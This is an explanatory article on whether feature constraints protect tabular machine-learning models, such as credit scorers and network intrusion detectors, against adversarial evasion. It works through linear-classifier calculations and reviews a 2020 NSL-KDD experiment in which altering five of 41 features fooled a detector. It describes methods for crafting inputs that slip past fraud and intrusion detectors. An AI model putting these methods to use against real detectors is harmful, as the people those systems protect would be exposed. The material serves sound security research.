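# Do feature constraints make machine-learning models on tabular data robust to adversarial examples?

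## What feature constraints are and how their effect is measured

Feature constraints are limits on how an attacker can change the inputs of a machine-learning model. The term is used mainly for tabular data, in which each row describes one case and each column, or feature, holds one fact about it. Banks use models trained on tabular data to score loan applications and detect fraud, and network operators use them to detect malicious traffic. These models can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed to make a model give the wrong output. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model without changing the model or its training data.

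Much of the theory of evasion was developed for images, where an attacker can change any pixel slightly and still have a valid image. Tabular data often restricts which changes are possible. A loan applicant cannot change their date of birth, and a form fails a simple check if the total debt differs from the sum of the separate debts. Such constraints might protect a model by ruling out the changes that would fool it, or they might block only the attacks that researchers borrowed from image recognition and leave many other harmful changes possible.

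### Which entries an attacker can set

A network flow is a summary of the packets that two computers exchange over one connection. The table shows how part of an invented flow changes when the sender adds ten packets of 100 bytes each without making the connection last longer.

| Feature | Before | After | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 10 | 20 | the sender |
| Bytes sent | 6,000 | 7,000 | the sender |
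| Packets received | 8 | 8 | the server |
| Bytes received | 9,000 | 9,000 | the server |
| Duration | 2 s | 2 s | largely the sender |
| Mean size of a sent packet | 600 bytes | 350 bytes | bytes sent ÷ packets sent |
| Packets per second, both directions | 9 | 14 | all packets ÷ duration |
| Bytes per second, both directions | 7,500 | 8,000 | all bytes ÷ duration |

The sender chose only the ten packets, but five entries changed. The outgoing totals are free features, which the attacker can change, and the server's totals are frozen features (also called immutable or uncontrollable), which the attacker cannot. The mean size and the two rates are derived features, which are calculated from other columns and must change with them. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) gives formulas for the derived features in a common set of flow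 features and recomputes the rates after each change to the counts. An attack that changes the byte total without updating the rate produces a row that no real connection could generate.

Deciding which features are free and which are frozen takes judgement. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, treats 42 of 82 flow features as free, on the rule that an attacker controls what its own host sends and when, but not the victim's replies or how the protocol software frames the exchange. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, by contrast, includes the number of packets the server sends back among the features that the attacker modifies directly. This has some merit, since a client that requests more data usually gets more packets in reply. Other schemes add intermediate groups. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection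 via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) has a class of indirectly controllable features, which are statistics that an attacker can shift by repeating its behaviour over many flows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, describe an earlier scheme with a separate group for features that are extremely difficult to modify.

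Duration makes the division even harder. If the sender spreads the same packets over four seconds, every rate in the table halves, and so does the rate at which the server's packets arrive, although the server sends the same number. An experiment that lets the duration change but holds every column about the server fixed would therefore test its model on impossible flows.

A loan application has three kinds of entry. Some cannot be changed, such as date of birth, some are chosen by the applicant, such as the requested amount, and some are calculated from other entries, such as total debt. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit-card debt. It also mentions a lender's rule that the loan may not exceed a certain percentage of income, which limits the requested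 amount. A domain constraint is a rule that every valid record obeys, whether it sets a type, a range or a relationship between features.

### Budgets, distances and projected gradient descent

Suppose a model *f* correctly assigns a record *x* to its class *y*. The attacker looks for a change δ such that *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*. Without a limit on δ, this is trivial, because a fraudster could replace the whole transaction with an honest one. Researchers therefore usually set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make, and measure the change with one of three distances. L0 distance is the number of features changed. L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one feature. An attack that raises one feature by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.4 has an L0 distance of 2, an L2 distance of 0.5 and an L-infinity distance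 of 0.4.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way to search within a budget, and several attacks on tabular models are adaptations of it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for neural networks. The method needs the model's loss *L*, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and the gradient of the loss, which shows for each feature whether a small increase would raise the loss or lower it. It then runs as follows:

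1. Start at the original record, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Move every feature by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result lies outside the permitted region, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Each PGD step is xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))], where Π is the projection. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step as large as the whole budget. PGD is a white-box attack because it uses the model's internal parameters. An attacker without access to them can run PGD on a substitute model and try the result on the real one. This is called a transfer attack. Tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, have no useful gradient, so attacking them requires other search methods.

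Researchers trust PGD largely because of results on images. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The permitted region was a box around each picture, so projecting a point back into it only required clipping each value separately.

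Projection is the difficult step for tabular data. Freezing a feature is easy, since the attack can skip it. Zaro's procedure clips each value to the range in the training data, rounds whole-number features, and puts every minimum, mean and maximum back in order. A rule such as "an applicant without a mortgage has no mortgage debt" is harder to handle because it splits the permitted region into separate pieces. The nearest valid record may be the one the attack has just left, so small steps can fail to make progress even when a valid adversarial example exists on another piece.

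### Four limits that papers often merge

An attacker may be called "constrained" because of any of four limits on the search for adversarial examples: which features can change, how many can change, how far each can move, and which combinations of values are valid.

A constraint can list which features an attacker may change, or it can cap how many. An attacker confined to five named columns of Zaro's 82 has one set to work with, while an attacker who may change any five can choose the best of more than 27 million sets. A cap of five is therefore a much looser constraint than a list of five. The 2020 intrusion-detection experiment, in which control of five random features was enough about half the time, used a list.

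Limits on how far a feature can change are seldom as uniform as those in an L-infinity budget. Some apply in only one direction. In software, for instance, an attacker may be able to add a component but not remove one without breaking the program. Other constraints apply to the combination of values in a row. A network flow can't have twenty packets, a duration of two seconds and a rate of nine packets per second, even though each value is ordinary on its own, because the rate would have to be ten.

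The limits work differently, so a finding about one does not carry over to another. Freezing the server's columns could protect a detector that relies heavily on them. The rule tying the packet rate to the packet count may not protect the same detector at all, because the attacker can satisfy it by recomputing one column.

### Why a small distance means little in a table

In images, all pixels share one scale, and a change with a small enough L2 or L-infinity distance is invisible. These distances are harder to interpret for tabular data because the columns have no common scale. For example, a raise of 100 dollars hardly matters, but it is an L2 distance of 100 if income is in dollars, while going from one open credit account to five is a distance of only 4.

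Researchers usually respond by standardising, so that one unit in each column equals one standard deviation. This removes the units, but a standard deviation doesn't measure what an attacker can do. Zaro's budgets apply to standardised logarithms, so the same step multiplies different features by different factors. A budget of 0.05 lets the typical free feature grow by a factor of about 1.18. At 0.2, the median factor is 1.9 and the middle half of the features ranges from 1.4 to 2.8. At 0.5, the median is 5.0 and the middle half ranges from 2.4 to 13. Zaro regards a rough doubling as plausible for a sender who controls its own packet sizes and timing, and keeps the largest budget only as a stress test.

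Distance measures fit categorical features worst. Models commonly use one-hot encoding, which stores a category as a row of zeros with a single one. Changing an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" turns a one into a zero and a zero into a one, which is an L-infinity distance of 1. Any L-infinity budget below 1 therefore rules out every real change of category, but it can allow an applicant who is 0.8 employed and 0.2 unemployed. Switching fully to "unemployed" has an L0 distance of only 1 when counted in original columns, yet as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, it can completely change the applicant's true risk.

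With images, a budget keeps the change small enough to preserve the true label, so an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Dyrmishi and colleagues report an opposing view from Kireev and co-authors, that a tabular attack is a real threat whenever the attacker can reach its goal with a record it can actually produce, however large the change looks and whether or not the true label changes. That argument is persuasive for fraud, where nobody compares the altered transaction with an original. It is weaker for credit, because an applicant who gets a loan by actually paying off a debt has not deceived anyone.

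### From rows of numbers to real objects

Attackers can rarely edit a row of data directly. They send packets or write an app, and the defender's software computes the features. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this distinction between objects and rows. The feature space is the set of possible rows, and the problem space is the set of real objects. A mapping φ turns an object *z* into its row *x*. The mapping usually has no inverse, because many objects can share a row and some rows correspond to no object. An attacker who has found a harmful row still has to find a transformation *T* of the object that produces that row or one close enough to it.

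Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint on that transformation. *Available transformations* are the edits the attacker can make, such as adding code to an app but not deleting any. *Preserved semantics* means that the altered object still does its job, which they propose to check with automated tests. A flooding attack that became too slow to flood its target would violate this constraint. *Plausibility* means that a person who inspects the object finds nothing odd, and often only a person can judge this. *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the change survives any cleaning before the data reaches the model, such as the removal of unused code. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025), a later journal version, lists "absent artifacts" in place of robustness to preprocessing.

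Meeting these constraints changes features that the attacker never meant to touch. Someone who adds a particular function call to an Android app also has to supply its parameters and import the code it depends on, and each of these may register as a feature. Pierazzi and colleagues call the results side-effect features and write them as a separate term, η:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η

Here δ* is the change the attacker wanted. The side effects do not follow the gradient, so they may help or hinder the attack, and the attacker generally cannot compute them in advance. In the flow above, the server might acknowledge the ten extra packets, which would change its own totals.

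Two theorems connect problem-space and feature-space attacks. A problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding feature constraints. The converse requires the attacker to know transformations that can produce any permitted feature change, which is a strong condition. A successful feature-space attack is therefore a warning, since the attacker may be unable to build the corresponding object. A proof that no feature-space attack exists is stronger evidence because it also rules out a problem-space attack, provided the feature constraints are no stricter than the real ones. If an experimenter holds the count of returning packets fixed but an attacker can raise it, the proof doesn't cover attacks that do so.

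Experiments on flow features mostly alter the feature values directly. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, for example, recomputes derived totals but does not claim that an attacker could produce every altered row by editing packets. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026), the attacker instead shifts its own packets in time, just far enough to move them across the boundary between two of the windows over which a detector computes its statistics. This changes the features without the attacker setting target values for them.

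### What a success rate measures

Most experiments report either the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack achieves its aim, or robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The two add up to one only when the model classified every attacked input correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 90 of 100 records correctly and an attack on those 90 flips 45, the success rate is 50% and robust accuracy over all 100 records is 45%. When feature constraints apply, an altered record that breaks one has to count as a failed attack. The formula that Dyrmishi and colleagues give for the success rate counts misclassified examples and leaves validity as a separate requirement, so readers need to check how a published rate treats invalid records.

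A perfect attacker can never do better under strict constraints than under looser ones, because the looser ones permit every change that the strict ones do. Real attacks are imperfect, so their success rates can mismeasure vulnerability. If an attack that obeys the constraints succeeds on 10% of records, at least 10% are vulnerable, but the other 90% may be safe or the attack may have missed changes that would work. An attack that ignores the constraints overstates the danger to the extent that it counts impossible records as successes. Its success rate is a reliable upper limit on vulnerability only if it finds every change that would work; otherwise, it gives no reliable limit in either direction.

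Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show that measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. They tested a detector of phishing addresses built with XGBoost, a widely used kind of tree ensemble, and averaged its accuracy over budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations. The average was 0.98 under ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from small changes in the model's output, which is practically the same as with no attack. It fell to 0.36 under Square Attack, a random search guided by the model's scores. A tree ensemble's output is constant between its thresholds, so ZOO mostly estimated a gradient of zero and had no direction to follow.

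PGD can also fail because its steps are too small. Rajhans and Khawarev ran ten steps of PGD at several step sizes on a neural network trained with intrusion data. Average accuracy was 0.776 with steps of 0.005 and 0.674 with steps of 0.1. It was 0.713 under FGSM, the single-step attack that PGD refines, so PGD with the smallest steps was weaker than FGSM. Ten steps of 0.005 cover at most 0.05, a sixth of the largest budget. None of these attacks respected relationships between features, and Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that this can produce records no real flow would generate. The 0.36 may therefore overstate what an attacker could do, while the 0.98 understates it.

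Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that introduced or applied attacks on tabular models, and found that 44 dealt with feasibility in some form. Of the 53, 38 included structural constraints, such as types and ranges, 33 kept some features fixed, and 28 included relationships between features. Only 13 enforced all three. The 28 include studies that relied on generative models to produce realistic rows without checking the rules directly. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding that up to 99% of the records from such models can violate constraints. Nineteen studies enforced relationships explicitly, some with attacks that satisfy the rules of credit-scoring and botnet data. An L0, L2 or L-infinity distance was an attack objective in 34 studies.

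AURORA, a recent evaluation tool, gives invalid examples less weight. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tests it on an intrusion detector with four features. Without constraints, HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels, changed 81.8% of the predictions, partly by writing values as high as 247,739 into columns that may hold only zero or one. After AURORA adjusted for distance and validity, the figure fell to 0.12%. A version of HopSkipJump that repaired the records after the attack changed 42.9%, A2PM, which draws its changes from patterns in the data, changed 89.2%, and ZOO changed none.

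AURORA discounts invalid examples, but its score can still be misleadingly high when the attacks produce few valid ones. In the worst case, it scored the detector at 73 out of 100 with the unconstrained attacks, a level it labels "robust", and at 13 with the repaired attacks and A2PM. Silva and colleagues present the higher score as an example of how a user can misjudge a model by testing it with the wrong methods. AURORA's three validity checks also cover only how categories are encoded, and an encoding error adds a penalty only when the record has already moved beyond a distance threshold. AURORA does not check dependencies between features, which Silva and colleagues leave to future work, so a flow whose byte rate contradicts its byte count would pass.

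## A linear classifier worked by hand, with five of 41 features free

The effect of freezing features is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total. For a record *x* with *d* features, the score is

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose that a positive score marks a network flow as malicious. The attacker then needs a change δ that brings the score down to zero, after which the slightest further change reverses the decision.

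### The smallest change that works

A change δ alters the score by w·δ, so the attacker needs w·δ = −s to bring the score s to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The smallest sufficient L2 change is therefore |s| / ‖w‖₂, and the attacker achieves it by moving each feature in proportion to its weight.

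Now let the attacker change only a set *S* of free features. The frozen features contribute nothing to w·δ, so only the free weights, w_S, remain in the denominator:

smallest L2 change = |s| / ‖w_S‖₂

The numerator stays the same because a frozen feature still counts towards the score. If its value looks suspicious, the attacker has to make up for it by changing the free features. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, derive the same result for rejected candidates who want to be selected. They point out that if all the free weights are zero, the candidate can't change the outcome.

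For L-infinity distance, the attacker does best by moving every free feature by the full permitted amount, ε, in whichever direction lowers the score. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute free weights, so the smallest sufficient ε is |s| / Σ|wᵢ|, summed over *S*. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives this formula for an attacker who can change every feature. A lemma in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) extends it to restricted attackers.

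Take 41 features, each with a weight of 1, and a record with a score of 2.

| Free features | Smallest L-infinity change | Smallest L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 2 ÷ 41 ≈ 0.049 | 2 ÷ √41 ≈ 0.31 |
| Any 5 | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 | 2 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.89 |

Freezing 36 features makes the attack 8.2 times as large in L-infinity distance but only 2.9 times as large in L2 distance, because the attacker can move an L2 budget between columns. An L2 budget of 0.31 moves each feature by 0.049 when spread over all 41 and by 0.14 when spread over five. An L-infinity budget limits each column separately, so the attacker can't transfer the frozen columns' unused budget to the free ones.

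Whether a factor of 8.2 matters depends on the attacker's budget and the records' scores. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) uses an L-infinity budget of 0.05 for credit and fraud data. At that budget, an attacker who controls all 41 features can overcome scores up to 2.05, and one who controls five can overcome scores up to 0.25. Freezing the other 36 features therefore protects the malicious records that score between 0.25 and 2.05, which could be nearly all of them or hardly any.

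### When no change is large enough

When features have unlimited ranges, an attacker can reverse any decision by moving one free feature with a non-zero weight far enough. Freezing the other features can make the required change larger, but it can't prevent the attack. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) state this result for loan applicants in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, and add that the guarantee can fail when features are bounded.

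Suppose every feature must lie between 0 and 1, and the record has a score of 6. An attacker who can change only five features, each with a weight of 1, can lower the score by at most 5, which is too little to reverse the decision whatever the perturbation budget. An attacker who can change all 41 needs to lower each by only about 0.15, if each has that much room. Bounds can also protect records with lower scores, such as the one that scored 2. If its five free features are all at 0.3, the attacker can lower the score by only 1.5.

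A single frozen feature can be enough to prevent approval. Ustun and colleagues describe a classifier of yes-or-no features, each with a weight of 1, whose threshold is so high that an applicant needs a "yes" on every one. They show that such a classifier can be the most accurate one possible for its data. With 41 features, an applicant with one frozen "no" cannot get approval by changing the other 40. This is bad for an honest applicant, who has no way to qualify, but the same property would protect a fraud detector.

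For linear models, Ustun and colleagues can check each record exactly. They express the permitted changes as an integer program, an optimization problem with whole-number choices. A solver then either finds the easiest permitted change that alters the decision or proves that none exists. In their experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second. A proof that no such change exists is a certificate for that record. They recommend loose bounds, because overly strict bounds would produce false certificates.

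Limits on the direction in which features can change can be just as powerful. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) models an attacker who can add keywords to a malicious PDF file but cannot easily remove them without breaking it. That attacker can use only features with negative weights, because raising any other feature leaves the score unchanged or makes the file look more malicious. In the example with 41 weights of 1, an attacker who can only raise values cannot lower the score, even with every feature free.

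### Unequal weights

If all the weights are equal, it doesn't matter which five features are free. Real models seldom weight their features equally, so the choice can determine whether an attack succeeds.

Suppose five of the 41 features have a weight of 5 and the other 36 have a weight of 0.1. The score again starts at 2, each free feature can move by up to 0.5, and no feature's allowed range limits that change. Any one of the five strong features can lower the score by 2.5, which is enough on its own. All 36 weak features together can lower it by only 1.8, so the attack succeeds exactly when at least one strong feature is free.

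There are C(41,5) = 749,398 ways to choose five features from 41, and C(36,5) = 376,992 of them contain no strong feature. A random five therefore contains at least one with probability

1 − C(36,5) / C(41,5) ≈ 49.7%

For twelve features chosen at random, the probability is 84%. If the same total weight were spread evenly, at about 0.70 per feature, an attack on any five features could lower the score by only 1.74 and would always fail, while an attack on any six could lower it by 2.09 and would always succeed. An attacker who controls all 41 features and has the same L-infinity budget would find the two models equally easy to attack.

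*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, 2020) reports an intrusion-detection experiment in which five random features were also enough about half the time. The calculation here illustrates a mechanism and does not explain that experiment or any other. Its weights are invented, and different weights can give different success rates. With three decisive features instead of five, a random five would succeed 33% of the time, and with ten, 77%.

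An attacker who may pick any five features will pick the strong ones and always succeed. One defence is to make the weights more even. Demontis and colleagues measure evenness as the sum of the absolute weights divided by *d* times the largest one. This gives 1 for equal weights and 0.14 for the uneven model above. Among the classifiers they tested on spam and malicious PDF files, the one trained to keep its largest weight small held up best as the attacker changed more features. On the PDF data, however, a less even classifier held up better than a more even one, because the measure counts changes in both directions and the attacker could change features in only one.

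*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) reports a similar benefit for Android malware. An attacker with full knowledge of a standard linear detector cut its detection rate to 60% by changing two features, but had to change fifteen to do the same to a version with more even weights.

Even weights make sense when the defender doesn't know which features an attacker will control, but a defender who does know may do better to concentrate the weight on the frozen features. In the uneven model, an attacker who controls all 36 weak features still fails, so a detector would be safe from this attack if its five strong features all came from the server's side. If one of them came from the sender's side, freezing the other 40 features would not help.

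### A rule between two features

Relationships between features change the calculation because an attacker who changes one feature must also change those that depend on it. Suppose every valid record has x₂ = 2x₁. If the attacker changes x₁ by *t*, then x₂ changes by 2*t* and the score changes by (w₁ + 2w₂)*t*, so the effective weight on x₁ is w₁ + 2w₂.

This can help the attacker. If both weights are 1, the effective weight of x₁ is 3. If the score starts at 2, the attacker can bring it to zero by lowering x₁ by two thirds, which also lowers x₂ by four thirds. An experimenter who treated x₂ as frozen would conclude that x₁ must fall by 2, three times as far.

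The rule can also make an attack impossible. If w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, the effective weight is zero, so no valid change to x₁ and x₂ affects the score. An attack that ignored the rule could appear to succeed by lowering x₁ by 1 and leaving x₂ unchanged, but no real object would produce that row.

These results are consistent with the principle that an extra constraint never helps a perfect attacker. With both weights equal to 1, the attacker needs an L2 change of at least 1.41 if they can set the two columns independently, 1.49 if they must obey the rule, and 2 if x₂ is frozen. The rule helps the attacker only in comparison with freezing x₂.

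Rules like this can also make a model look much more fragile than it is. Because x₂ is always twice x₁ in valid data, the model's accuracy depends only on w₁ + 2w₂, so the data doesn't determine the two weights separately. Weights of 2 and −1 give the same scores on every valid record as weights of 200 and −100. With the larger pair, however, an attack that ignores the rule needs to change x₁ by only 0.01, though checking that x₂ = 2x₁ would stop it.

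Derived features in network flows work the same way. In the previous section's original flow of ten packets over two seconds, sending one extra byte raises the mean packet size by 0.1 bytes and the overall rate by 0.5 bytes per second. The effective weight of a sent byte is therefore its own weight plus 0.1 times the weight of the mean plus 0.5 times the weight of the rate. For extra packets, such a sum is accurate only for small changes, because the packet count is in the denominator of the mean size.

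Some relationships between features are causal, not arithmetical. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2021) uses a model in which savings equal income plus a personal component, so a rise in income brings an equal rise in savings. The effective weight of income is then the sum of the weights on income and savings, although the applicant can still change savings separately. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) warns that advice that ignores such links may require more effort than necessary from a rejected applicant, or may not work at all. An attack makes the same two errors when it ignores the rule between x₁ and x₂.

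### Random subspaces and chosen columns

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) appears to give a general answer to how much a restriction protects. Its theorem covers an attacker confined to a random subspace of *m* dimensions, meaning all combinations of *m* directions drawn uniformly at random. For a linear classifier with *d* features, the smallest L2 change that alters the prediction is then, with high probability, about √(*d*/*m*) times as large as it is without the restriction. The proof projects the classifier's weights onto the subspace, which keeps about *m*/*d* of their squared length. The smallest change is inversely proportional to the length that remains.

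Because of the square root, even severe restrictions offer limited protection. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as large as one who can use them all. When Fawzi and colleagues restricted attacks on image networks to between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions, the average factor was within 10% of the prediction.

The theorem applies to L2 distance and an attacker who finds the best change within the subspace. For non-linear models, the boundary between classes must also be smooth and nearly flat, and the smaller *m*/*d* is, the flatter it must be. The theorem does not cover tree ensembles, because their boundaries are made of flat pieces that meet at corners. The approximation is also good only when *m* is in the hundreds. For five dimensions out of 41, it predicts a factor of 2.9, but the bounds in the proof guarantee only that the factor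 lies between about 1.5 and 8.6 with 90% probability.

The larger problem for tabular data is that five columns are not a random subspace. Each direction in a random subspace mixes all 41 features, so it almost always includes some of the strong ones. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) proves a closely related fact, that a random rotation spreads any fixed vector almost evenly over the coordinates. Five chosen columns include only their own features, which may all be weak. The predicted factor of 2.9 is therefore a poor guide to the uneven model. There, the smallest L2 change is 50 times as large as an unrestricted attacker's when all five free columns are weak, 2.2 times as large when one is strong, and practically the same size when all five are strong.

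Robustness depends on how closely the free directions line up with the weights or, in a non-linear model, with the gradient of the score. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) makes this alignment central to its analysis. If the free directions are at right angles to the gradient, moving along them brings the record no closer to a locally flat boundary. An attack can therefore be much harder in one experiment than in another, even if both free six columns. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), for example, frees six chosen continuous columns and freezes every one-hot column, so its results depend on how heavily the model relies on those six.

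Choosing the columns at random makes their average effect predictable, but with only five columns, a single draw can be far from that average. Godfrey and colleagues show that, for L-infinity distance, a random set of columns retains on average a share of the total absolute weight equal to its share of the columns. On image networks, this average predicted the success of PGD well, and success fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the inputs. That figure is a poor guide to five of 41 columns, although they make up 12% of the inputs. A tenth of the inputs to their largest network is about 15,000 values, enough for strong and weak ones to balance out, but five columns are often too few for that. In the uneven model, five random columns can lower the score by 1.74 on average, which is too little for the attack to succeed, yet it succeeds in almost half of the draws.

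## The 2020 intrusion-detection experiment with five random features

In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley and four co-authors tested whether models are safer in constrained domains, where only some inputs are possible, than in image recognition. Their constrained domain was network intrusion detection, and they attacked models that classify network flows as benign or as one of several kinds of attack.

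In the main experiments, the attacker could change any feature as long as the result was a permissible flow. A final experiment also froze features at random, and the attack still succeeded almost half the time when it could change only five of the 41 features. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constraints "do not appear to make a domain robust". A journal version, *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, 2022), reports the same experiments but limits the conclusion to networks.

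### The data and the models

The five-feature result comes from NSL-KDD, a set of connection records derived from simulated traffic in a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) found serious flaws in KDD Cup 99, an earlier set made from the same traffic. In that set, 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. When the researchers trained 21 classifiers, 98% of the training records and 87% of the test records were classified correctly by all 21, so almost any method looked good.

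To build NSL-KDD, Tavallaee and colleagues deleted the duplicates and sampled the rest so that hard records became more common. They kept 99% of the distinct test records that at most five of 21 classifiers classified correctly, but only 17% of those that all 21 classified correctly. The result has 125,973 training records and about 22,500 test records. Each record is either benign or belongs to one of four attack classes. Denial of service overloads a machine, and probing gathers information about a network. In a remote-to-local attack, an outsider gains access to a machine, and in a user-to-root attack, an ordinary user gains full control of one.

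The 41 features fall into four groups.

| Group | What it describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | the connection itself | duration, protocol, service, bytes in each direction |
| Content | events inside the session | failed logins, operations on access-control files |
| Time-based | connections in the past two seconds | number to the same host, share to the same service |
| Host-based | the last 100 connections | the same kinds of count and share |

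The last two groups cover other connections too, so a sender can influence them only through its behaviour over many flows.

The second network dataset, UNSW-NB15, is newer. UNSW, an Australian university, made it with a commercial traffic generator that mixed normal activity with nine types of attack. For comparison, Sheatsley and colleagues used two image datasets without constraints, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

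They trained small neural networks on all four datasets. Accuracy averaged 77% on NSL-KDD, 75% on UNSW-NB15, 98% on MNIST and 82% on GTSRB. The accuracies on the two intrusion-detection datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, were in line with other published results, but the detectors were weak. One NSL-KDD model classified 2,532 of 6,416 unaltered malicious flows (39%) as benign. The attack success rates below count only malicious flows that the model detected before they were altered.

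### Reading the permitted combinations off the data

Sheatsley and colleagues call a feature *primary* if its value limits the values that other features can take. A *secondary* feature imposes no such limits. For NSL-KDD they chose the protocol as the primary feature. TCP sets up a connection before it carries data, UDP sends data without one, and ICMP carries control messages such as pings. Many services run over only one of these, and a UDP flow cannot have TCP's packet flags. A rule for TCP has the form

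protocol = TCP ⇒ (x₁ ∈ Y₁) ∧ (x₂ ∈ Y₂) ∧ … ∧ (xₙ ∈ Yₙ)

where Yᵢ is the set of values that feature *i* may take in a TCP flow.

An algorithm then fills in the rules from the training data. It permits a feature with a protocol if at least one training record contains both. One-hot encoding turns the 41 features into 123 columns, and the algorithm permits 112 of them for TCP, 29 for ICMP and 27 for UDP. An attacker can therefore change far more columns in a TCP flow than in an ICMP or UDP flow.

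Rules learned this way can be too strict, since they forbid any combination that is possible on a real network but missing from the training data. They can also be too loose, because they cover only which values can occur with each protocol, not the arithmetic between columns. In a training record from a denial-of-service attack, reproduced by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, 25 of 138 recent connections went to the same service, and the column for that share is 0.18. An adversarial attack could raise the share to 0.9 without changing either count and still satisfy every protocol rule. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) adopted the same form of rule in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* and noted that the 2020 work gives less attention to numerical relationships. Their filter checks that yes-or-no columns contain only zeros and ones and that services and flags match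 the protocol, but it doesn't check such ratios either.

Rules written by hand can also be wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian, 2020) requires the share of connections to the same service and the share to different services to add up to one. In the record above, these shares are 0.18 and 0.05, which add up to 0.23.

### The adaptive saliency attack

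The attack is a version of the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which tries to change as few features as possible. Sheatsley and colleagues chose it because nobody looks at a network flow the way people look at a picture, so the number of features an attacker must control matters more than how visible the change is. Their adaptive version works on a malicious flow as follows:

1. For each column, calculate how a small increase would change the model's output for "benign" and the sum of its outputs for all the other classes.
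2. Keep the columns for which these two effects have opposite signs. If an increase favours "benign", plan to raise the value, and otherwise plan to lower it.
3. Change the column with the most influence.
4. Check the result against the protocol rules, and repair the flow if it breaks one.
5. Stop if the model now labels the flow benign or if the attack has reached its L0 limit. Otherwise, start again from the altered flow.

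The original JSMA moves every feature in one direction, which the user sets in advance. A version that selects the direction for each feature had a higher success rate.

The repair in step 4 can change a flow substantially. In the paper's example, the attack starts with a UDP flow that uses TFTP, a simple file-transfer service, and finds that changing the service to FTP would help most. FTP occurs only with TCP, so the algorithm switches the protocol to TCP, restricts the rest of the search to columns that TCP permits, and sets every other column to zero, including the one for TFTP. This produces a permissible TCP flow, but all the extra changes count towards the L0 distance.

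However, the published algorithm seems to miss a case, because it resets columns only when the protocol changes. If the attack turns on a different TCP service for a web flow, no step turns the old one off, so the flow could have two services at once. The journal version lists this as impossible for a real flow. Sheatsley and colleagues write of "switching" services, so their code may have handled this case separately.

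### Results when the attacker can change any feature

The attack almost always worked when the protocol rules were enforced and no features were frozen. Sheatsley and colleagues altered the 3,884 malicious flows that one NSL-KDD model had detected, changing an average of 4.18 of the 123 columns. The model then classified about 99% of the flows as benign. The journal version gives the success rate for user-to-root attacks as 3.99%, but this is probably a misprint, because the 2020 table has "3.99%" where its pattern calls for "3:99%", meaning 99% for class 3.

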